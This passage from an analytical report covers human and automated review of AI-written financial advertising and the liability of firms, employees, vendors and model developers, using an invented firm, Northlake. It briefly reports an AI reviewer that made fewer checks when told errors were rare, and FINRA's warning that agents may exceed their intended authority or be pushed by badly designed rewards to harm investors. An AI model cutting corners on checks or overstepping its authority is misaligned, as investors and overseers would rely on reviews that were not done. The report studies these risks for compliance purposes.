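The rates in the last row come from medical notes, so the row is only a rough guide to what could happen if most of the misleading messages were half-truths. The screen would release six times as many misleading messages as in the starting case. It would also send fewer messages to reviewers, which could be mistaken for an improvement.

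When errors are rare, most flags are false alarms. In the starting case, two-thirds of the flagged messages are misleading. If only 100 messages are misleading, that share falls to 15%. Gehrmann and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which one query in 10,000 is malicious and a filter wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The filter would block about 100 harmless queries for each malicious one. A reviewer with a queue like that could easily get into the habit of approving everything.

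### How well people catch a machine's errors

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers recognise every misleading message the screen sends them. The best recent evidence on whether they do comes from medicine. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors.

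The doctors were checking text in their own field, yet they caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. For each error, 13 to 15 doctors failed to correct it adequately, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one message containing an error.

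Other evidence is more favourable. *For the record*, a review of research on automated medical notes, reports that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The difference may arise partly because speech-recognition errors often produce odd words that a reader notices, whereas a language model's errors tend to read smoothly.

The evidence also conflicts on whether omissions are especially hard for people to catch. The same review suggests that they are, because the reader has to recognise what is absent. But Fox and colleagues note that the doctors in the Biro experiment caught omissions about as often as other errors. If that holds for advertising, human reviewers would help most by catching omissions, which automated screens are worst at detecting.

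The table adds reviewer error to the starting case. It assumes that reviewers correct every error they catch, that all 10,000 messages then go out, and that reading each message takes one minute.

| Share of misleading messages that reviewers catch | Misleading messages sent: screen, then review of 1,350 | Misleading messages sent: review of all 10,000, no screen |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 0 |
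| 90% | 190 | 100 |
| One-third | 700 | 667 |
| **Reading time** | **About 23 hours** | **About 167 hours** |

If reviewers do no better than the doctors, 7% of the messages sent are misleading even with a good screen. Review quality therefore matters more here than small improvements to the software.

Northlake could give reviewers the list of likely inferences and missing facts with each draft, so they have something specific to look for. It could also plant known errors in the queue to measure how many reviewers catch.

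An AI reviewer also catches more faulty drafts when it makes more checks. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model checked drafts by looking up lines in companies' financial statements. With no look-ups it caught none of the faulty drafts, with one it caught 32%, with three 48% and with nine all of them. When the model was told that 3% of the drafts were faulty, although the true figure was 30%, it made 7.2 fewer look-ups on average. A firm using an AI reviewer should therefore set a minimum number of checks and avoid telling it that errors are rare. The study did not test human reviewers, though it would be surprising if they were unaffected.

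### Reading everything or reading a sample

Universal pre-approval, in which a person reads every message before it goes out, catches more misleading messages than checking any sample, provided the reviewers stay alert. If reviewers catch 90% of misleading messages, roughly half as many get through as under screened review. If they catch only a third, universal pre-approval stops just 33 more than screened review and takes seven times as long. FINRA's Notice 26-14 would let broker-dealers decide whether to use universal pre-approval for each type of retail communication.

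Automated review also costs less. In *Better Bill GPT* (2025), models checked legal invoices more accurately than human reviewers did, for between $0.003 and $0.13 each compared with more than $4. An invoice usually has a clearer right answer than an advertisement, so the savings will probably carry over to marketing review better than the accuracy will.

A firm that reviews only some of its messages can catch more misleading ones by choosing those most likely to mislead. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 messages mention returns, and 30% of those mislead, compared with 5% of the rest. Reviewers who catch 90% of the misleading messages they read would find 540 by reading those 2,000, but only about 180 by reading 2,000 at random. This works only if the firm correctly judges which messages are most likely to mislead.

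Random sampling is still useful for testing that judgement. If Northlake samples 300 of the 8,650 messages its screen released, it can expect three or four to be misleading. Reviewers who catch a third of errors would find about one on average, with a 31% chance of finding none. The firm therefore can't conclude much from a clean sample unless it knows what share of errors its reviewers catch.

For most firms, it is sensible to have a person approve every template and fixed advertisement, screen all individual messages, read the riskiest ones in full and sample the rest. Reading every message in full makes sense for small mailings, new products and the first weeks of a new system, when nobody yet knows its error rate.

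### Limits and hand-over points in live chat

A reviewer can take a day to approve an email, but a customer in a live chat expects an answer within seconds. Software can still check each reply before it appears. If a reply fails the check, the chatbot should use approved text or offer to connect the customer with a person, because the software may flag an acceptable reply, and blocking it would leave the customer without an answer.

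Firms should screen the AI's answers as well as customers' questions, because in 2.9% of the conversations that Dou and colleagues compiled, the question was harmless but the answer broke a rule. They should also check the conversation as a whole, since five accurate replies about returns can together mislead a customer if none of them mentions risk.

Some situations call for a person whatever the check finds:

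- The customer asks which investment to choose or what it will earn.
- The customer has misunderstood something important, for example by asking, "So I can't lose money?"
- The customer mentions debt, bereavement or another sign of vulnerability.
- The customer makes a complaint or disputes a charge.

If the customer has misunderstood, the chatbot should correct the mistake at once, using approved text, and then offer to hand the customer over to an employee. The employee needs the transcript to avoid repeating questions and to correct anything the chatbot got wrong. If nobody is available, such as late at night, the chatbot should stop discussing the product and arrange a call.

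AI agents need limits on what they do as well as what they write. FINRA warns that an agent may act beyond the authority its user intended, and that a badly designed reward could lead it to make decisions that harm investors. An agent that Northlake rewards for new deposits should not also be able to choose which clients to contact.

### What the archive should contain

Northlake should keep the employee's request and the version of each fact the system used, in addition to the prompts, outputs and model versions that FINRA suggests storing. It should also record what the checks flagged, which version of the checking software ran, who approved the email and what they changed. A broker-dealer should log the recipients too, because the audience affects both its retention and review duties, as the law firm Covington notes.

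Rejected drafts are also worth keeping. Without them, Northlake could not tell whether fewer flags meant the system was writing better copy or the screen had stopped working.

If the retired client complains that nobody told her about the fee, Northlake can use the log to find and write to everyone whose email used the same template and fact store entry.

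## Who is liable for what a generative system says

A generative model cannot pay damages or lose a licence, so liability for its misleading messages falls on people or companies. When such a message gets past a financial firm's safeguards and the firm sends it, the firm is nearly always liable. Others may also be involved. An employee may have approved the message, an agency or influencer may have passed it on, a vendor supplied the software, and another company trained the model. These parties are liable in narrower circumstances, which depend mostly on what they knew and who is bringing the case.

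### The firm that runs the chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week. But the airline did not allow applications after travel, a rule stated on a page linked from the chatbot's answer.

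Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He held that a company is responsible for everything on its website and that customers need not check one part of the site against another. He found negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

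The *Moffatt* decision carries little weight as precedent. It comes from a small-claims tribunal, which Business Law Today notes is not a court. Hedley (2024), in a post to a legal mailing list titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also defended itself poorly. It said nothing about how the chatbot worked and did not file the contract terms it relied on. A bank with records of careful testing would at least have an answer to a negligence claim.

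A German appeals court reached a similar result in May 2026 and gave fuller reasons. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the case, in which a consumer group sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company run by two doctors known from social media. Its chatbot had told users that the doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, but neither had completed the specialist training.

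Aesthetify replied that a contractor had built the chatbot using only accurate text from the company's website, and that the chatbot composed its answers autonomously. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held that the chatbot was merely a technical means by which the company spoke to customers. After the complaint, Aesthetify had quickly stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter, which showed the court that the company controlled the chatbot. The court also rejected the argument that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. It reasoned that many people trust machines more than humans, and that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot it expected customers to distrust.

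The judges did not decide whether a company is liable for a false answer that a user provokes with a leading question. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final in June, and an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice was allowed.

DLA Piper knew of no similar US decision at that time. A California statute, AB 316, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense in a civil suit that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute causation, foreseeability and its share of the fault.

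DLA Piper suggests that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable (liable without fault) for their chatbots' statements. The two rulings only partly support this. *Moffatt* rested on negligence, and the Hamm court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims but not to compensate patients. The FTC can also obtain an order to stop without proving fault.

### Who "makes" a statement

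In US securities fraud cases, Rule 10b-5(b) applies only to someone who "makes" a misleading statement. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011) that a statement's maker is whoever has "ultimate authority" over it, meaning control over both the wording and the decision to publish.

In *Janus Capital Group, Inc. v. First Derivative Traders* (Midpage), the disputed statements were in prospectuses for the Janus funds. They described policies to curb market timing, rapid trading that can hurt long-term investors. New York's attorney general alleged that the funds' adviser and its parent company had secretly allowed the practice. Investors in the parent sued, arguing that the adviser had helped to write the prospectuses. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that Janus Investment Fund had made the statements because it was a separate legal entity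 with authority over them. The court added that hosting the prospectuses on a Janus website did not change this.

The majority compared the adviser to a speechwriter, who drafts words that somebody else decides to deliver. The comparison suits a language model well, because Northlake decides whether to use the model's draft and is therefore the maker of the statement. This holds even if nobody read the email, since the test is who had authority over it rather than who exercised that authority, and Northlake could have read, changed or stopped the email. According to Cooley's *Supreme Court limits 10b5 liability to companies and company officials making statements*, the Court also treated attribution as strong evidence of who made a statement, and the email would carry Northlake's name.

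*Janus* gives more protection to everyone else involved. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Narrowly Defines Those Who "Make" Actionable Statements under Rule 10b-5* (2011) notes that the decision shields people who help prepare press releases and similar material from private suits under the rule. An agency or software vendor can therefore usually defeat an investor's claim under paragraph (b), even if its text was plainly false.

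Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act gives the SEC more options because it covers obtaining money or property "by means of" a misleading statement, rather than making one. In a 2014 opinion discussed in *We Intend to Resolve the Ambiguities* (Martens, Mugmon and colleagues, 2015), the SEC read this to include a person who uses someone else's false statement, if the statement is connected to the money or property obtained. The opinion is weak authority because an appeals court vacated the order for lack of evidence. But other courts had already declined to apply the maker test to Section 17(a) because that section is worded differently.

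### The employee who pressed send

An employee who is not the maker of a statement can still be liable for spreading it, as the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019). Francis Lorenzo was director of investment banking at a broker-dealer. In October 2009 he emailed two prospective investors that a waste-to-energy company had $10 million in "confirmed assets", though he knew it had just disclosed total assets of less than $400,000. His boss had supplied the content of the emails and approved them.

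The SEC had fined Lorenzo $15,000 and barred him from the industry for life. The Court assumed that he was not the maker, but held by six votes to two that someone who disseminates a false statement with intent to defraud violates paragraphs (a) and (c) of Rule 10b-5, which cover fraudulent schemes and practices. Justice Thomas dissented, arguing that Lorenzo had only pasted in his boss's text and that the ruling removed the distinction between committing a fraud and assisting one.

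The majority in Lorenzo v. SEC accepted that liability would typically be inappropriate for someone like a mailroom clerk. Lorenzo, by contrast, had signed the emails as a vice president and invited the investors to call him with questions. A junior employee who runs a mailing tool is closer to the clerk, unless he knows the text is false.

The SEC can charge a person with aiding and abetting if he knowingly or recklessly gives substantial help to someone who violates the law. But the majority in *Lorenzo* reasoned that if the maker of a false statement had no intent to deceive, there may be no violation to assist. This reasoning has become more important now that models write copy. Suppose a model drafts an email telling clients that Northlake's portfolio gained 24%, and no manager has seen the figure. A salesman recognises it as false and forwards the email anyway. He might escape an aiding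 charge because the managers were innocent, but under *Lorenzo* he is liable for forwarding the email.

An employee who sends the email without reading it probably lacks the necessary intent. The SEC could still order him to stop under its separate power over anyone who was "a cause" of another's violation and should have known that his conduct would contribute to it. Negligence is enough to show that he was a cause if the firm's violation itself requires only negligence.

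### Supervisors and executives

Supervisors can be liable for messages they never saw. The SEC can sanction a firm or an individual for failing to reasonably supervise another person who violates the securities laws. A supervisor has a defence if the firm had procedures that should have prevented and detected the violation, and the supervisor followed them and had no reason to think that others were not following them.

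The law on failure to supervise fits AI-written text badly because it requires a violation by another person, and a generative system is not a person. If no employee did anything wrong, a supervisor could argue that there was nobody he failed to supervise. The SEC would probably do better to charge the firm under the Advisers Act's compliance rule, which requires written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations, and to charge the executive who neglected those policies with causing the firm's violation. Broker-dealers have less room for the supervisor's argument because FINRA can enforce its supervision rule even if no other violation occurred.

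Investors can also sue the people who control a firm, such as a majority owner or chief executive. Under Section 20(a) of the Exchange Act, a controlling person shares the firm's liability unless he acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. Some courts also require the investor to show that the controlling person played a culpable part. In either case, the investor must prove that the firm violated the Exchange Act, which for a misleading advertisement generally requires proof of scienter. If nobody at Northlake knew or recklessly ignored that the 24% was invented, the claim against the chief executive fails along with the claim against the firm.

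### Agencies, influencers and other outside authors

The SEC and FINRA treat outside material as a firm's own in two situations. *Entanglement* means the firm helped prepare the material, for instance by giving an influencer a script. *Adoption* means the firm endorsed it later, for instance by reposting it.

Suppose a public chatbot that Northlake does not run tells someone that the AI Portfolio is low-risk. Northlake is probably not responsible for that answer, even if the model learned about the portfolio from Northlake's website. If Northlake posts a screenshot of the answer, it has adopted the claim and must be able to defend it.

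German advertising law has a comparable rule for copy that a platform generates. *Trust is not enough*, a comment on a German Supreme Court decision, discusses a retailer that supplied product data to Google, which turned the data into advertisements. The retailer was liable for the advertisements and could not plead that it had no influence over them, because it could have secured some. The comment contrasts this with an earlier case, in which a retailer was not liable for an independent affiliate that created its own product and merely linked to the retailer's offers. A bank that lets an advertising platform write its copy looks more like the retailer that supplied the data.

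An outside advertising agency may also be liable. In FTC cases, an agency is liable if it actively helped create a deceptive advertisement and knew or should have known it was deceptive. The FTC tells agencies not to rely solely on a client's assurance that it has evidence for its claims. An agency that sent a client AI-written copy without reading it would have trouble arguing that it played no active part.

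An intermediary that writes nothing can also be liable. In *FTC v. LeadClick Media* (2016), the Second Circuit held liable a company that managed a network of online marketers, some of whom promoted weight-loss products on fake news sites. LeadClick was liable because it knew about the deception and either took part in it or had the authority to control it.

Influencers have duties of their own. Anyone paid by an issuer, underwriter or dealer to publicise a security must disclose the payment and its amount. FINRA could fine M1 Finance over its influencers' posts, but it generally cannot discipline influencers who do not work for a member firm.

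### Software vendors and the Rytr case

The main American dispute over toolmakers' liability concerns Rytr, whose AI writing service included a feature that generated customer reviews and testimonials. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the FTC alleged in 2024 that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, and that the feature's likely only use was to produce fake ones. The FTC argued that Rytr had given others the means to deceive and that the service was unfair. It did not accuse Rytr of posting any reviews itself.

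Rytr did not admit liability but accepted a ban on offering any service for generating reviews, according to JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider*. Two FTC commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who became the agency's chairman in 2025.

In December 2025 the FTC cancelled the ban at its own initiative. Its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concludes that the original complaint never described a violation. The FTC recognises at least three situations in which a supplier is liable for providing the means of deception:

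- It gives sellers marketing material that is itself deceptive.
- Its product is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to deceive people.

The complaint did not fit any of them. It did not allege that Rytr had written deceptive marketing material, that anyone had published a generated review, or that Rytr knew of such use. The tool also had a legitimate purpose, since a real customer could use it to draft an honest review. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the case against Rytr would apply equally to makers of pencils, printers and word processors.

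The comparison with pencils is not entirely fair, because a pencil does not contribute any facts, whereas a tool that turns a few words of input into a detailed review has to supply details the user did not. The 2024 majority had a reasonable concern about a feature that could produce thousands of convincing testimonials from people who did not exist. The weakness in its case was that it had not shown that any consumer read one.

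Vendors of financial copywriting tools still face some liability risk after the reversal. If a vendor supplies a stock phrase such as "growth without the worry" for use with any fund, it may have provided deceptive marketing material. If it can see from its logs or customers' complaints that the tool keeps quoting returns without deducting fees, it may have reason to know how customers are misleading people. The FTC's change of view does not bind the states or a later Commission. No court has ruled on either position, because Rytr consented both to the ban and to its removal.

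Vendors to lenders face a further risk because the Dodd-Frank ban also covers service providers. The definition of a service provider excludes support services of a kind businesses generally use, which probably leaves out a general word processor with an AI feature. The definition could still include software designed to write and target loan offers.

A vendor is most clearly responsible for its own advertising. If it sells a tool as "fully SEC-compliant" and the tool omits net returns, it has misled its customers directly. According to the order in Rytr's favour, companies should still answer for deceiving consumers about what their generative AI can do.

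### Model developers

The company that trained the underlying model is further removed from the advertisement. It usually does not know that Northlake exists, so it is difficult to prove that the company knew or should have known about a particular falsehood.

The closest American decision concerns defamation. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company. According to the law firm Benesch, the court reasoned that a reasonable reader would not take the statement as fact because OpenAI had warned that its output might be inaccurate. The court also found that OpenAI lacked the required state of mind.

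A financial firm should not expect the same warning to protect its own chatbot. ChatGPT's developer cannot know the answer to everything people ask it, but Northlake knows its own fees. A customer who asks about them on Northlake's website can reasonably expect the right answer. The Hamm court's reasoning supports this view, as does the FTC's position that general disclaimers may not cure a specific false impression.

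### Whether Section 230 protects text a model composes

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from liability for what other people post. Under Section 230, no provider or user of an online service can be treated as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". Information content providers include anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

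The section gives Northlake almost no protection, because if Northlake's own system writes about Northlake's portfolio, the information does not come from somebody else. Vendors and developers have a better argument, since they can say that the user's prompt determines the content, and that the model draws on other people's writing and is a neutral tool like a search engine.

The counterargument is that a model composes sentences that no third party wrote. Courts often ask whether a service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. Suppose a Northlake employee types "gained 18%" and the tool corrects only the grammar. The misleading figure came from Northlake, so the vendor could plausibly claim protection. If the tool adds "Our clients sleep better" without being asked, the vendor helped create the misleading part.

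Justice Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 hearing that AI-composed content might fall outside Section 230. The law's two main sponsors in Congress, Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, have also said that it does not protect generative AI's output. None of these remarks binds a court, and the issue appears to remain unsettled. Based on the statute's wording, the case against protection seems stronger when the model adds a claim that was not in the prompt.

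In LG München I (2026), a Munich court made the same distinction under European law. Two publishing companies complained that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had associated them with fraud and subscription traps. The court found that the summary contained accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages. It treated the text as Google's own statement and denied Google the protection that EU law gives to companies hosting other people's content. Google argued that users could check the links, but the court held that this did not excuse a false statement.

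The ruling is an interim injunction from a lower court, and Google says it will appeal, according to Security Management. Schneier and Sanders (2026) welcomed it in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* as the kind of accountability AI companies need.

Developers may also invoke the First Amendment. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* describes a possible defence based on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the U.S. Supreme Court protected platforms' choices about how to arrange other people's speech. The defence would help little with financial advertising, because misleading commercial speech has no constitutional protection.

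### What a vendor contract can shift

An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover another's losses. Northlake could ask its vendor for one covering legal costs, settlements and damages that result from faults in the software. This would shift the final cost to the vendor, but Northlake would remain liable to its clients and the SEC.

A firm cannot shift some losses to its vendor. If an adviser is suspended, it must serve the suspension itself, and a vendor cannot restore its reputation. SEC settlements commonly forbid the firm to seek reimbursement for a civil penalty. Courts have refused to enforce indemnities for deliberate or reckless securities fraud, because a firm that could pass on the cost would have less reason to avoid committing fraud.

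Many standard software contracts protect the vendor by disclaiming the accuracy of AI output and capping damages at a year's fees. Some also require the customer to indemnify the vendor for the customer's use of the output. If Northlake pays $60,000 a year under such a cap and owes clients $2 million, it can recover at most 3% of the loss from the vendor. Even with an uncapped indemnity, a customer can recover only what the vendor can afford to pay.

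For a firm with little bargaining power, a broad indemnity may be worth less than terms such as access to logs, notice before the vendor changes the model, and the right to test the new version first. These terms help the firm prevent violations and prove that it took care.

Northlake also cannot use its client agreement to avoid liability. The Advisers Act voids any term that waives compliance with the Act, so a clause making clients accept all AI errors would not excuse a misleading advertisement.

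### Who can sue

| Who brings the case | Usual route | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | Securities Act, Exchange Act and Advisers Act | Must prove scienter under some provisions |
| FINRA | Discipline under its own rules | Reaches only member firms and their people |
| FTC | Ban on deceptive practices | Cannot act against banks |
| State authorities | State securities and consumer-protection laws | Powers vary by state |
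| Brokerage customer | FINRA arbitration | Generally cannot bring in the software vendor |
| Advisory client | Cancellation of the contract under the Advisers Act; state-law claims | No federal damages under the Advisers Act |
| Investor who bought or sold securities | Rule 10b-5 | Must prove scienter, reliance and loss |
| Competitor | Lanham Act | Must show harm to its own sales or reputation |

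Customers of a broker-dealer can require it to arbitrate before FINRA, and most account agreements require customers to arbitrate there too. Customers can claim negligence, misrepresentation or poor supervision, and may cite a breach of Rule 2210 as evidence. Arbitrators usually give no reasons for their awards, so these cases may compensate some customers without clarifying the law on AI-written text.

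Clients of an investment adviser have a narrow federal remedy. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that they cannot sue for damages under Section 206 of the Advisers Act. But they can ask a court to cancel an unlawful advisory contract and return what they paid, less the value of any service they received.

Suppose a client invests $10,000 because of the Northlake advertisement, and the portfolio falls to $8,000 before fees. Northlake charges her 1.5% of the $8,000, or $120. If she cancels the contract, she could recover up to $120, perhaps with interest, but not the $2,000 she lost on the investments. She would need another claim to recover that loss, such as negligent misrepresentation or breach of fiduciary duty under state law.

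An investor can recover damages under Rule 10b-5 only if she bought or sold securities and proves that she relied on the false statement. Tailored messages make it harder for investors to sue as a group, because each may have read something different. Federal law also blocks most large class actions that use state law to allege misstatements about nationally traded securities. If 50,000 clients each lose a small amount, few will find it worthwhile to sue alone, so much of the enforcement falls to regulators.

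States can do some of it, because they keep the power to investigate and sue even SEC-registered advisers for fraud.

### The Northlake advertisement that nobody approved

Suppose a marketing employee at Northlake opens a copywriting tool that is sold by Tessel, an invented vendor, and runs on another company's model. He enters the portfolio's name, the 18% gain and the supplier's leaflet about its sentiment score. The tool writes the advertisement, adds the line about sleep on its own, and emails the result to 5,000 prospective clients before anyone at Northlake has read it.

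Northlake is liable under the Marketing Rule for showing the 18% without the net return, and for implying that AI helped to choose the investments. The SEC does not have to prove anyone intended this. Northlake is also the maker of the statements under *Janus*, but an investor suing under Rule 10b-5 would struggle to prove scienter unless someone senior knew what the tool was sending or that it often wrote misleading copy. Section 230 does not protect Northlake, because the advertisement is its own.

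The employee is not the maker of the statement. If he did not know about the fee or the unused sentiment score, and his managers told him that the tool checked its own output, he faces little risk of liability. If he knew that the score had never changed a trade and recognised the false claim in a preview, *Lorenzo* applies to him.

The compliance chief is in a stronger position if Northlake had a working rule that someone must review each mass email and the employee secretly bypassed it. If Northlake had no such rule, the SEC could charge the firm with inadequate policies and might charge her with causing the violation. The chief executive would face the same risk if he had told staff to let the tool send emails that no one had reviewed. Investors could hold him liable as a controlling person only if they first proved that the firm committed fraud.

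Tessel did not have information about the fee or the portfolio's losses, and Northlake supplied the 18% figure. An investor could not treat Tessel as the maker of the statement. The SEC would have to show at least that Tessel should have known its tool would contribute to a violation. It might be able to, because the tool wrote an unsupported reassurance about an investment and Tessel designed it to send copy without review. The case would be much stronger if earlier customers had complained about the same fault. If Tessel had promised "compliant" copy, Northlake could also sue it for breach of contract or misrepresentation, subject to any cap on damages.

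**The model developer** has the least exposure to liability because it supplied a general tool and knew nothing about the portfolio. Its exposure would be greater if it had marketed the model specifically for writing financial promotions and ignored evidence that the model left out fees.

If an advertising agency had operated the tool for Northlake, the agency would have taken an active part in creating the advertisement. The FTC could argue that an experienced agency should have asked whether the 18% was before or after fees. Northlake would still be liable for the email and would probably have to pay any SEC penalty itself.
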